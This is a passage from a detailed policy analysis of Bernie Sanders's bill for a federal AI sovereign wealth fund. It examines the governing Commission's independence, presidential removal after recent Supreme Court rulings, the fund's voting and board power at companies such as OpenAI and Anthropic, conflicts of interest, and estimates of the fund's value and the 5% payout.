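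- **During the term.** For two years after first being appointed, a commissioner would have to stay out of decisions "uniquely affecting" a company that had formerly employed the commissioner, a spouse or a dependent. A former OpenAI employee could still vote on a policy for every model developer. The rule also refers only to former employment, so it doesn't clearly cover a commissioner whose spouse still works for the company.
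- **Afterward.** A former commissioner could not take a job, a board seat or any payment from a covered company for five years. This is a heavy restriction if the definition covers hundreds of companies, though it would not stop a former commissioner from joining a law firm or investment firm that serves them.

The bill sets no penalty for breaking these rules. They also apply only to commissioners, not to the Commission's staff or the people it places on company boards. Staff would still face some restrictions, because a separate criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances.

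### Pay, staff and money

Commissioners would earn a daily rate based on level IV of the Executive Schedule, the federal pay scale for senior officials. Level IV is just under $200,000 a year, or about $750 a day. A commissioner who worked 100 days a year would earn about $75,000, plus travel expenses.

Congress often pays a daily rate to members of temporary advisory panels, who have other jobs, so it is an odd choice for commissioners who would oversee an estimated $7 trillion in shares. The rate would apply only to a commissioner "who is not an officer or employee of the Federal Government", which implies that serving officials could also be commissioners. The bill would not stop the Majority Leader from putting a deputy Treasury secretary, who would already answer to the President, on a list.

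The chair would hire and fire staff without following civil service rules, although the full Commission would have to confirm the executive director. No employee could earn more than level V of the pay scale, about $185,000. The chief investment officers of large public pension funds often earn several times that, so the Commission might struggle to recruit experienced managers. The Commission could also borrow staff from other agencies at no cost and hire consultants, subject to the same pay ceiling.

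The Fund's own assets and income would pay for all of this. That would give the Commission some independence from Congress, which could not cut its budget each year as it can for most agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a comparable arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But the Fund would hold nothing until companies handed over their first shares, and many AI companies pay no dividends. The bill provides no start-up money, so the Commission might have to sell stock to pay its first salaries.

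Placing the Commission "within the Department of Treasury" weakens its independence. When Congress put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission inside the Department of Energy, it barred anyone elsewhere in the department from directing the commissioners. Sanders's bill has no such provision. It also gives roles to two secretaries whom the President can fire at will. The Treasury secretary would set the value of shares that have no market price, and the Commission would have to consult the labor secretary on how it managed the Fund.

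### What the public would see

At least once a quarter, the Commission would have to publish how it voted its shares in each company and what each vote was about. It would not have to explain its reasons or announce a vote in advance. The records would have to be machine-readable, so a journalist or researcher could easily compare votes across companies.

The Commission would also publish a yearly report on its work inside company boardrooms, but the drafters made a mistake. The report must describe the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of a covered company. Another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so the report would always be empty if the bill were read literally.

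The drafters almost certainly meant the Fund representatives, whom the Commission would place on company boards. Congress could fix the error by changing one word. Until then, the Commission could publish its shareholder votes without reporting what its representatives did on the boards, where they would help make many of the most important decisions. Even with the correction, the report would have to leave out nonpublic information that could move the share price. A decision to delay a new model, for example, might stay secret until the company announced it.

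### Could the President fire the commissioners?

Under the bill, the President could remove a commissioner "only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress wrote the same grounds into the law that created the FTC in 1914. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that these grounds barred President Franklin Roosevelt from firing an FTC commissioner over policy.

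President Trump challenged that rule in March 2025 by firing the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of anything on the list. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

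Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, that other officials use that power on the President's behalf, and that voters can hold the President responsible for those officials only if the President can dismiss them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the Constitution does not specifically address removal, and that the ruling unsettled a practice dating back to the first modern independent agency in 1887.

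Supporters of the bill could argue that the Commission, unlike the FTC, would not use executive power. The Court relied on the FTC's authority to write binding rules, decide cases itself and sue companies. The Commission would do none of these things, since the Treasury would collect the tax and the FTC would enforce the split. The Commission would vote shares, which any owner can do. The Court also accepted that Congress can create bodies with no executive power, citing federally chartered organizations such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University.

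That argument would probably fail. Unlike the Boy Scouts, the Commission would manage federal property, using the government's shares to pursue goals set by Congress, such as worker welfare and public safety, even when private shareholders objected. According to the majority, an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties.

An earlier case, *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), is even closer. In it, as Ballotpedia notes, the Supreme Court struck down a limit on removing the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The agency was running two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and a lawyer defending the limit argued that the agency had stepped into the role of a private party. The Court replied that the agency's authority still came from a special law, and that interpreting and carrying out that law was executive work. The Commission's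 work would be executive for the same reason.

If a court struck down the removal clause, the rest of the bill would probably survive, because the Supreme Court has usually removed only the unconstitutional limit and left the agency in place. The commission would then keep all its powers under the bill but lose the independence in its name. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked in *Slaughter* whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them, a question senators can consider before they vote on this bill.

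A President could take control without replacing all seven commissioners. The bill doesn't specify how many must be present to make a decision. The usual rule, which the Supreme Court applied to the FTC in 1967, is that a majority of members can meet and a majority of those present can decide. The President could fire the three commissioners from outside the governing party and leave their seats empty. The other four could still meet, and three of them could decide how to use half the votes in every covered company.

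In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the economist Baker, who admires Sanders, opposes the bill partly because he thinks Trump's conduct shows why it is often a bad idea for the federal government to run private businesses. The ruling in *Slaughter* strengthens his objection because it means the bill's main legal barrier between the President and the Fund would probably not hold.

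Some supporters of public ownership might welcome presidential control, since voters can remove a President but not a commissioner. Avi-Yonah points out that the government, unlike California's public pension fund, has to face voters. He sees this mainly as a danger for politicians, whom voters may blame if an AI company partly owned by the public causes serious harm. The risk of blame could make a President more careful about safety, but it could also lead a President to delay bad news or unpopular layoffs until after an election.

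### Can Congress limit the President to a list?

The lists raise a separate constitutional problem. Under the Constitution, the President nominates senior officials and the Senate decides whether to confirm them. The House has no part in the process, yet the Speaker would control three of the seven lists.

Congress can set qualifications for an office, such as experience managing a pension fund. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court warned that qualifications must not narrow the choice so much that Congress in effect picks the official. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it held that congressional leaders could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission who enforced the law.

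The bill falls somewhere between setting qualifications and making the appointment. It sets no minimum length for a list, so the Speaker could send one name. The President would then have to nominate that person, which would be hard to distinguish from an appointment by the Speaker. A list of 20 qualified people would give the President a real choice but still exclude everyone the Speaker disliked.

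*Slaughter* did not decide whether such lists are legal. But the majority wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the President with people "with whom he cannot work", which suggests the Court would be skeptical of them.

Congress has used a legally safer method for the board that runs the federal employees' retirement savings plan. For two of its five seats, the President must consider recommendations from the Speaker and the Senate Majority Leader, who consult the minority leaders, but doesn't have to follow them. A court might treat the lists in Sanders's bill as non-binding too. The President would still have a reason to choose from the Majority Leader's lists, because the Majority Leader largely controls which nominees get a vote in the Senate. The Speaker has no such power, so a President could ignore the other three lists with few consequences.

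### How much like the Federal Reserve?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the Commission as bipartisan and "modeled on the Federal Reserve", a design meant to keep politics out of the Fund's decisions. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates largely free of presidential control. The Commission shares some of the Federal Reserve's features but lacks several that protect the central bank's independence.

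| | Federal Reserve Board | The Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven | Seven |
| Appointment | President and Senate | President and Senate, from congressional leaders' lists |
| Term | 14 years, staggered | 5 years, not staggered |
| Limit on members from one party | None | Four |
| Money | Own income, outside Congress's control | The Fund's assets and income |
| Place in government | Outside any department | Within the Treasury |
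| Outsiders who share in decisions | Heads of regional banks, on interest rates | None |
| Protection from removal | Upheld in June 2026 | Same wording struck down at the FTC in June 2026 |

Commissioners' terms are short enough that a President could fill every seat on the Commission in a single year. By comparison, one seat on the Federal Reserve Board normally comes open every two years, so a President fills about two of the seven in a four-year term.

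The legal difference is even greater. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection against removal in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, over an accusation of mortgage fraud. The Court held 5–4 that she was entitled to see the evidence and respond before he could remove her.

The majority relied on the history of central banking. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and kept both independent so that politicians could not manipulate the currency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls *Cook* the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter* and suggests that other agencies may need a similar precedent from the country's early years to qualify for one.

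The Commission's defenders could point to the First Bank, because the federal government owned part of it, as it would own part of each AI company. But the First Bank was independent because its directors answered only to the private shareholders. Under Sanders's bill, a government commission would instead choose as many of each company's directors as its shares allowed. The Commission also would not set interest rates or manage the currency, the functions that led the Court to treat the Federal Reserve differently.

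Congress could still make the Commission harder for one party to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If every decision needed five votes, the four members from the President's party could not act alone. But the Commission would deadlock more often, and when it did, the company's private shareholders would decide the vote without it. The rule would also work only if the fifth vote came from a real opponent of the President's party, so Congress would have to reserve some seats for the other party instead of only limiting each party to four.

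## What could the government do with half the votes?

With exactly half the votes, the government could block any measure that needs a majority of a company's shares, but it could not pass one if every other owner voted against it. Other owners rarely all vote, so the government would usually win in a company with many shareholders. It could elect the whole board of directors, which goes beyond the equal representation Sanders described before the bill's text came out.

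### Five goals in no particular order

The Commission, a body of seven presidential appointees, would have to "exercise all voting and governance rights" attached to the Fund's shares. Unlike an ordinary investor, it apparently could not ignore a ballot, even on a routine matter such as the choice of an auditor. If the bill covered 300 companies and each held ten shareholder votes a year, the Commission would have to make 3,000 voting decisions annually.

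The Senate bill requires the Commission to manage the Fund to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among covered companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't define or rank these goals. Worker welfare could refer to a company's own staff or to everyone whose job its products might replace. The fair competition goal applies only to covered companies, a limit that the sponsor's summary leaves out, so it would not protect a start-up with less than $200 million in AI receipts from its larger rivals. Solvency means only the ability to pay debts, so a company that never made a profit could stay solvent as long as investors kept funding it. The bill also doesn't specify whether the solvency goal refers to the companies or the Fund.

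The goals would often conflict. A data center with its own gas turbines creates construction jobs and raises emissions. Delaying a risky model might protect the public but force the developer to lay off staff. The Commission could decide either way and cite one of the five goals. That leaves it free to weigh each case but makes it hard to prove that the Commission ignored its instructions.

### Blocking a measure and passing one

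OpenAI and Anthropic, like many other large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs shareholder voting at both. The table applies the state's default rules, some of which a company can change, to a government with exactly half the votes.

| Decision | Votes needed | Could the government pass it alone? | Could the government block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resolution, such as approving a stock plan | More than half of the shares present | Only if some private shares are absent | Yes |
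| Electing a director | More votes than rival candidates | Only if some private votes are absent or split | Yes, by backing someone else |
| Merger or change to the charter | More than half of all shares | No | Yes |
| Removing a director in mid-term | More than half of all shares | No | Yes |

Turnout makes the difference in the first two rows. Suppose the government has 100 votes and private owners have 100, but only 80 of the private votes are present. A resolution then needs more than 90 of the 180 votes, so the government can pass it alone. Individual investors in American companies typically vote only about 30% of their shares, so the government would win nearly every ordinary vote at a company like Nvidia. At a private company with a dozen large investors, all of them might vote, and if they all opposed the government, the vote would tie and the resolution would fail.

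Low turnout would not help the government pass a merger or a change to the charter, because an absent share counts as a vote against. But if the company bought back even one private share after the tax, the government would hold a majority of all the shares and could win these votes too. The directors would still have to approve such a measure before the shareholders could vote on it.

According to the sponsor's summary, the Commission would use its voting shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". But shareholders do not vote on most decisions that worry the public, such as releasing a model, replacing staff with software or building a data center. Managers make those decisions, and the board of directors oversees the managers. The government's influence would therefore depend mainly on whom it put on the board, a subject the summary doesn't mention.

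### Half the board, all of it or none

The bill requires the Commission to fill "the largest number" of board seats that the Fund's shares entitle it to. In his earlier New York Times essay, Sanders had instead promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board". The Washington Times (2026) repeated that phrase the next day, and Fortune (2026) wrote of "equal board seats", but both articles appeared before there was a bill.

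Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, whether or not they have a majority. Each share carries one vote for each open seat. Suppose ten seats are open, and the government and private owners each hold 100 shares. The government can give 100 votes to each of its ten candidates. If private owners vote only 80 of their shares, none of their candidates can get more than 80 votes, so the government wins all ten seats. If they vote all 100 shares for the same ten rival candidates, all twenty candidates tie and nobody wins. The existing directors then stay in office, and a Delaware court can appoint a custodian to run the company if the deadlock threatens to continue.

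The rule could give the government every board seat or none, but probably not half. A company could argue that exactly half the votes does not "entitle" a shareholder to any seats, because the other shareholders could always force a tie by voting together. The Commission would reply that it must take every seat it can win. That reading fits the words "largest number" better.

Guaranteeing the Fund half the board seats would require a different system. Under cumulative voting, which Delaware allows if a company's charter provides for it, an owner can concentrate all its votes on a few candidates. To guarantee k of n seats, an owner needs more than k/(n + 1) of the votes. On a ten-seat board, five seats take more than 5/11 of the votes (about 45.5%) and six take more than 6/11 (about 54.5%), so half the votes would guarantee exactly five. Few large companies use cumulative voting. Congress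 could instead reserve half the seats for the Fund.

Even an equally split board might not give the government equal power. Under the charter in force before Anthropic's IPO, its chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). A similar rule would let management win whenever the two halves of the board disagreed and the chief executive was on the private side.

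The Commission would also need 1,500 directors to fill half the seats on 300 ten-member boards, or 3,000 to fill them all. The bill requires directors to be "qualified" but sets no qualifications, and it doesn't cover their pay or how the Commission could replace a director who ignored its wishes.

### Founders with extra votes

A founder with 60% of the votes can decide most matters alone. The government would receive half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes, so the founder would be left with 30% of the votes and the other private owners with 20%. The founder could then block a proposal the government supported only if every other private owner also voted against it. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller part of its value. He would face this change at Meta's AI business if it kept the same classes of shares.

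Many company charters turn founders' shares into ordinary one-vote shares when they pass to a new owner, which could undo much of that effect. Suppose a company has 80 ordinary shares and 20 founders' shares with ten votes each. If the government's matching shares kept their votes, it would have 280 of 560 votes, or 50%. If its 20 founders' shares became ordinary ones when the Treasury put them into the Fund, it would have only 100 of 380 votes, or 26%, and the founders would keep a 53% majority.

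The bill overrides charter provisions that would prevent a company from issuing the shares, but not provisions that would later convert the shares if they were transferred. The Treasury could argue that no transfer had taken place, because the Fund is part of the Treasury. Congress could settle the matter by stating that the government's shares keep their votes.

### Would the tax reach special control rights?

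Some AI companies have created stock that gives control but no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company went public, describes two such classes. Class T stock lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Class T also consists of one share and that issuing new stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1%.

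The tax applies to "stock" and follows the existing classes, so on the plain reading Anthropic would have to issue a second Class T share and a second Class F share to the government. If the two Class F shares split the 50.1%, the government would get 25.05% of the votes from that class. It would also get half of the remaining 49.9%, or 24.95%, for a total of exactly 50%.

Anthropic could object that these powers belong to particular holders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page on the company's website, describes Class T as stock that only the Trust holds. Two shares also can't each carry 50.1% of the votes, and the bill has no rule for dividing a power that a company designed for one owner. The answer would matter a great deal:

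| The government's position at Anthropic | If it receives every class | If it misses the two control shares |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the company's value | 50% | 50% |
| Votes on most matters | 50% | 24.95% |
| Votes for a majority of the board | 50% | None |

Even if it received shares of every class, the government could not choose the board's majority alone. The government and the Trust would each have one Class T share, so the sitting directors would stay if the two disagreed. Low turnout would not break the tie, because the Trust would have a strong reason to vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If the government also took half of their special voting shares, they would probably need its agreement to overrule the Trust.

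The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through another special class of stock, called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Foundation's board has sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds that stock. OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval to issue more Class N shares, but the bill overrides approval requirements in a company's governing documents. The government could therefore receive as many Class N shares as the Foundation has, and neither could then appoint a director without the other.

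Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, which is critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. The government might therefore have some say over removals through its other shares, even if the tax did not cover Class N shares.

One of the Foundation's most important safety powers would probably survive the tax. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and the memorandum provides for a contract giving the committee effective approval over the company's safety decisions. The government would not get a share of that power because the tax applies only to stock. Other companies could copy this arrangement by moving their founders' or trustees' powers into contracts before the tax took effect. To prevent that, Congress would have to extend the tax to control rights.

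### Directors who may put the goals first

Directors of a Delaware company normally owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A director who knowingly sacrificed their interests to an outside cause could be sued. A Fund representative would instead have to advance the bill's five goals. Under the bill, this would count as consistent with a director's duties even when it cost the company or its other owners money.

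Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model in June, but a Fund representative persuades the board to wait until December for more safety tests. Shareholders who sued over the delay might well lose under existing law, because courts already give directors wide latitude over business decisions. The bill would remove the doubt by barring shareholders from collecting damages from the representative for putting public safety first and from asking a judge to reverse the board's decision on that ground.

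The American Action Forum concludes that private directors who sided with the representatives would also be immune. The bill is less explicit. Under its text, "no representative, and no action of a board" can be challenged, but other directors aren't mentioned. A court would probably protect them too, because holding them liable for their votes would amount to challenging the board's action.

The protection applies only to claims that a decision advanced the goals. A representative who took a bribe or traded on inside information would still be liable, and anyone injured by an AI product could still sue the company. Avi-Yonah notes that shareholders generally don't have to pay for harms their company causes and that insurance often covers directors. A harder problem is that almost any decision can be described as serving one of the goals. If a representative voted to keep an unprofitable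 factory open as a favor to a senator, the other shareholders would have to prove that worker welfare was not the real reason.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The bill's shield would let a Fund representative depart from that balance and put jobs or emissions ahead of Anthropic's safety mission as well as its profits.

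OpenAI's directors must already disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security matters. The shield would change little for those decisions, but it would let the government's directors also disregard those interests when they decide matters affecting jobs and the environment.

### One owner in every competitor

The government would own half of each of several competing companies. Suppose OpenAI could earn an extra $1 billion by cutting its prices, but Anthropic would lose $1.5 billion as a result. An investor who owned only OpenAI would welcome the cut. But the government would gain $500 million from its half of OpenAI and lose $750 million from its half of Anthropic, so the Fund would be $250 million worse off, even though customers paid less.

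American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, published before the bill's text, argued that government directors would try to manage the whole industry instead of helping one company beat its rivals. The bill's goals give some protection against this, because they include fair competition and leave out profit. The Commission could support a price cut by OpenAI under those goals. But members of Congress who wanted more money to distribute would have a reason to press for less competition.

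Federal antitrust law prohibits share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. The think tank overstates this when it calls common ownership "generally illegal", since index fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock legally hold shares in most large competing companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act also bars the same person from serving as a director of competing companies, so the Commission would have to put different people on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic.

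The American Action Forum points out that different people on rival boards would still represent the same owner. The federal antitrust agencies have argued that a company can break Section 8 by placing different people on the boards of two rivals. That argument would be hard to use against the Commission, because the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) that the Postal Service was not liable under the antitrust laws since it was part of the federal government.

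The bill would bar the Commission from using its rights in competing companies in a way that coordinates, "or has the effect of coordinating", how they compete. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when every representative has the same goals. The bill also names no enforcer and sets no penalty, and the rule applies to the Commission without mentioning its representatives.

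Taken strictly, the rule would obstruct one of the main uses Sanders has in mind. In his office's press release, he said the American people must be able to slow AI down. If the Commission delayed a dangerous type of model only at OpenAI, customers could buy a similar one from Anthropic. Delaying it at both companies would protect the public better, but the two compete partly on release dates, so a joint delay would have "the effect of coordinating" them whatever the Commission intended. Congress could add an exception for safety. It could also require the delay by law, which would not depend on the government owning any shares.

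### Owner, regulator and customer

Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the government cannot remain neutral toward companies it partly owns. According to Leddy, DeHaven points out that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes and investigates them, and can sue, prosecute or subsidize them.

Owning half would change what some of these decisions cost the government. If a safety order reduced a company's value by $1 billion, the Fund would lose $500 million. If a federal agency overpaid the company by $100 million, the Fund's stake would gain up to $50 million, so the waste would look less expensive than it was. Both effects would give officials a reason to be lenient with companies in the Fund.

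The American Action Forum expects the conflict to spread beyond government. It predicts that business customers would choose AI suppliers for their connections to the White House, that companies would use government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, and that private directors would give in for fear of retaliation. It doesn't estimate how common any of this would be. The last prediction is most plausible at a company that depends on federal contracts, because the government would control half the votes and account for a large part of the company's sales.

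Private shareholders can have conflicts of interest too. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. But the government's conflict is more serious because, unlike Broadcom, it can prosecute Anthropic and write rules for Anthropic's competitors.

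Avi-Yonah thinks the need for Congress to pass a law partly answers the objection. A public vote would make the arrangement more open than a stake the President negotiated privately, but it would not change officials' incentives afterward. The bill also puts no barrier between the Commission and the agencies that regulate or buy AI.

### The case for a public veto

Sanders replies that the alternative is worse. He told the Associated Press that his plan was a major step away from giving "unilateral and total power to a handful of multi-billionaires". He also told reporters, according to Roll Call, that control over voting shares would let Americans "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives". One of his three main reasons for the plan, according to Jacobin, is that voting stock would let the government steer companies' decisions more directly.

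Even some people who reject the method like the aim. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) praises both democratic control and sharing the wealth but favors a different remedy. Avi-Yonah, who sees control as the main reason for public ownership, favors a "golden share", a special share whose control rights do not depend on how much of the company its holder owns.

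A veto would be most useful for pending decisions that need board approval. With half the seats, the government's directors could stop a developer from selling itself to a foreign buyer or publishing a model that could help people make weapons. They could act before any harm occurred and without a new regulation.

Half the votes would be much less useful against harm already under way. If a company was already selling a dangerous model, a tied board would leave it on the market, and the government would need a majority to withdraw it. The government could often win a majority at a company with thousands of scattered shareholders. But if a private developer had a few united owners, they could block a safety measure as easily as the government could block a risky release.

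## How much would the Fund be worth, and could it pay 5% a year?

Sanders's office estimates that the Fund would be worth $7 trillion. That is reasonable at recent share prices if more than half the value of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon lies in their AI businesses. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each person in the United States. Dividends would cover only a small part of that. Based on 2025 figures, six of the largest covered companies would have paid the Fund about $25 billion in dividends, so it would have needed to sell shares to raise most of the rest.

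### Testing the $7 trillion

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office bases the figure on "current valuations" but has published no list of companies and no calculation. NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* adds only that the office worked from the stock of the top AI companies. Without a list, nobody outside the office can tell whether it counted whole companies or just their AI businesses.

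Market values allow a rough check. A half share worth $7 trillion implies covered businesses worth $14 trillion. Six of the largest companies with covered businesses were worth more than that at the end of 2025:

| Company | Market value, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.5 trillion |
| Alphabet | $3.8 trillion |
| Microsoft | $3.6 trillion |
| Amazon | $2.5 trillion |
| Meta | $1.7 trillion |
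| Broadcom | $1.6 trillion |
| Total | $17.7 trillion |

A 50% stake in these six companies would be worth almost $8.9 trillion, not counting OpenAI, Anthropic or any smaller company. The office probably left out some large companies or counted only parts of them. A market slump does not explain its lower figure, because the Congressional Research Service found that American stock valuations were still historically high in August 2026.

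Counting only part of a mixed company's value would be consistent with the bill, which taxes the company's AI business after the split. If Nvidia and Broadcom count in full, they contribute $6.1 trillion. Adding OpenAI, worth $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale, and Anthropic, worth $965 billion shortly before Sanders introduced the bill, brings the total to about $7.6 trillion. The other $6.4 trillion would have to come from Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and would be 55% of their combined value of $11.6 trillion.

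| Part of the four companies' value that counts as AI | Covered businesses | The Fund's half | 5% a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10.5 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $260 billion | $770 |
| 55% | $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| 90% | $18 trillion | $9 trillion | $450 billion | $1,320 |

The middle row is believable if all of Google Search and all of Amazon's cloud division end up on the AI side. If the AI companies get only the models and the data centers that run them, the first row is more likely. The Fund's value would therefore depend heavily on where the Federal Trade Commission divided each company. The table leaves out Oracle, Tesla, SpaceX and many smaller companies, which would add to every row.

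Adding up market values counts some wealth twice. Amazon's and Alphabet's share prices already include their stakes in Anthropic, which were worth over $300 billion at its IPO price. But that is only about 2% of $14 trillion.

A bigger weakness is that the estimate uses prices set by investors who did not expect the bill to pass. Phillip Magness, the economist who warned about offshoring, told The Center Square that the tax would lower those valuations. The new shares alone need not reduce a company's total value, since they only divide it among more owners. But investors might pay less for a company that had just been forced to split, would find it harder to raise money, and had directors with goals other than profit. Magness did not estimate the drop. If it were 20%, the Fund would start at $5.6 trillion and could pay out $280 billion, or about $820 a person.

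Prices can also move quickly for reasons unrelated to the bill. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia falls more than 6 per cent* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost more than $400 billion in market value within a few days in November, after news about its chief executive. If the Fund had owned half of Nvidia, it would have lost more than $200 billion. If the price stayed down for a year, the maximum payout would fall by about $10 billion, or $29 a person.

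### How the bill calculates the 5%

The U.S. Senate bill sets the yearly amount with a formula:

amount = 5% × average month-end value of the Fund − reasonable costs of running it

If the Fund's average value were $7 trillion, 5% would be $350 billion before costs. The Center Square divided that by the population and got $1,045 a person, which implies about 335 million people. The population is now closer to 342 million, which gives about $1,023. Costs of 0.05% of the Fund's value, or $3.5 billion, would reduce each person's payment by about $10.

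The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so the average would normally use twelve month-end values. But the formula skips any month in which the Fund held nothing. If companies handed over their first shares in July, and the Fund was worth $7 trillion at the end of July, August and September, Congress could appropriate the full 5%, or $350 billion, for that year, even though the Fund had held shares for only three months.

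Averaging protects the payout from one bad month, but it also delays the response to a crash. If the Fund were worth $7 trillion at eleven month-ends and $3.5 trillion at the twelfth, the average would be about $6.7 trillion. The payout could then reach $335 billion, nearly 10% of the Fund's remaining value. Alaska's fund averages over five years instead of one, so its payout falls more gradually after a loss.

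The average for a year would also be unknown until 30 September, the last day of that year, and Congress would usually have to vote on the money months earlier. Congress could solve this by appropriating whatever amount the formula produced, instead of a fixed sum, and having the Treasury send the payments after the year ended.

### Companies without a market price

The formula values publicly traded shares at their market price. The Treasury secretary would value other shares using the most recent transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and would have to update that value at least once a year.

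The price in a private developer's most recent share sale can overstate what the company is worth. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for preferred shares that make up 1% of the company. The whole company is worth less than $100 billion, because ordinary shareholders are paid after preferred shareholders if it is sold, which makes ordinary shares less valuable. The Fund would own half of each kind of share, so the Treasury would overstate the value of the Fund's stake if it applied the investor's price to every share.

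Yearly updates could also leave old prices in the average long after the stock market had fallen. If the Treasury valued a private developer in September and listed AI companies lost half their value in October, it could keep using the September figure for almost a year. The secretary would have a political reason not to update it sooner, because a higher value would allow larger payments.

### Would Congress have to pay anything?

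The bill's text does not obligate the Fund to make public distributions, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that it would be "obligated" to do so, and the press release and the sponsor's summary both say the bill "would guarantee" that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's life.

The bill would put shares and income into the Fund automatically, but Congress would have to pass another law before any money could leave it for public payments. The 5% is "authorized to be appropriated", which in federal budgeting means that Congress has approved a purpose and an amount but has not yet provided the money. Without an appropriation, which the President could veto, nobody would receive a payment, however much cash the Fund held.

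A permanent appropriation in the bill would have avoided this step, as it does for Social Security benefits, which are paid without a yearly vote. The authorization is also a weak upper limit, because a later Congress could pass a law to spend more, such as 8% of the Fund. The bill doesn't specify whether Congress, after appropriating nothing one year, could add the unused 5% to the next year's.

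The bill also doesn't set aside any of the money for cash payments. It lists direct payments with health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, to be provided "in such manner as Congress may provide". The payment of just over $1,000 would use the entire $350 billion. If Congress spent half of that on services, the payment would be about $510.

Newsday reported that the payments would come first and public services would share in later gains if the companies grew. The press release puts them in the same order. The bill's text sets no such order, so Congress could spend the first year's money entirely on housing.

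The bill is just as unclear about who would get a payment. It refers to "the American people" and to everyone "in the United States", which could mean citizens or residents. Sanders's figure assumes that children receive the same as adults. If only adults qualified, each would get about $1,300, but a couple with three children would get $2,600 instead of $5,100. Congress would also need to decide whether the payments were taxable and whether they reduced a family's food stamps or other benefits.

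Even the full payment would be small compared with a lost salary. When NPR's interviewer asked how much $1,000 would help if AI permanently changed the economy, Sanders replied that the public's representation at the companies was "the more important point". His office expects the Fund to do more as AI companies grow. To pay everyone $10,000 a year, the Fund would have to hold about $68 trillion. The covered businesses would then have to be worth nearly $137 trillion, about twice the value of all listed American companies at the end of 2025.

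### How much cash would dividends bring in?

According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. The bill would not require any company to pay a dividend. Its 5% is a percentage of the Fund's value, not the "expected 5% dividend from the AI companies" that Munis described.

Large AI companies pay much less than 5%. The table shows what the same six companies paid in their 2025 financial years (for Nvidia, the year to January 2026).

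| Company | Dividends paid | The Fund's half |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $12 billion |
| Broadcom | $11 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Meta | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Nvidia | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Amazon | None | None |
| Total | $51 billion | $25.5 billion |

The Fund's half of the dividends would cover about 7% of the $350 billion and pay each person about $75. These estimates are on the high side because the table counts whole companies. Microsoft's dividend, for example, comes partly from office software, which might stay outside its AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic would add nothing, since neither pays a dividend. Some companies have raised their dividends since 2025, but even if the total had doubled, the Fund would still receive about a seventh of what it needed.

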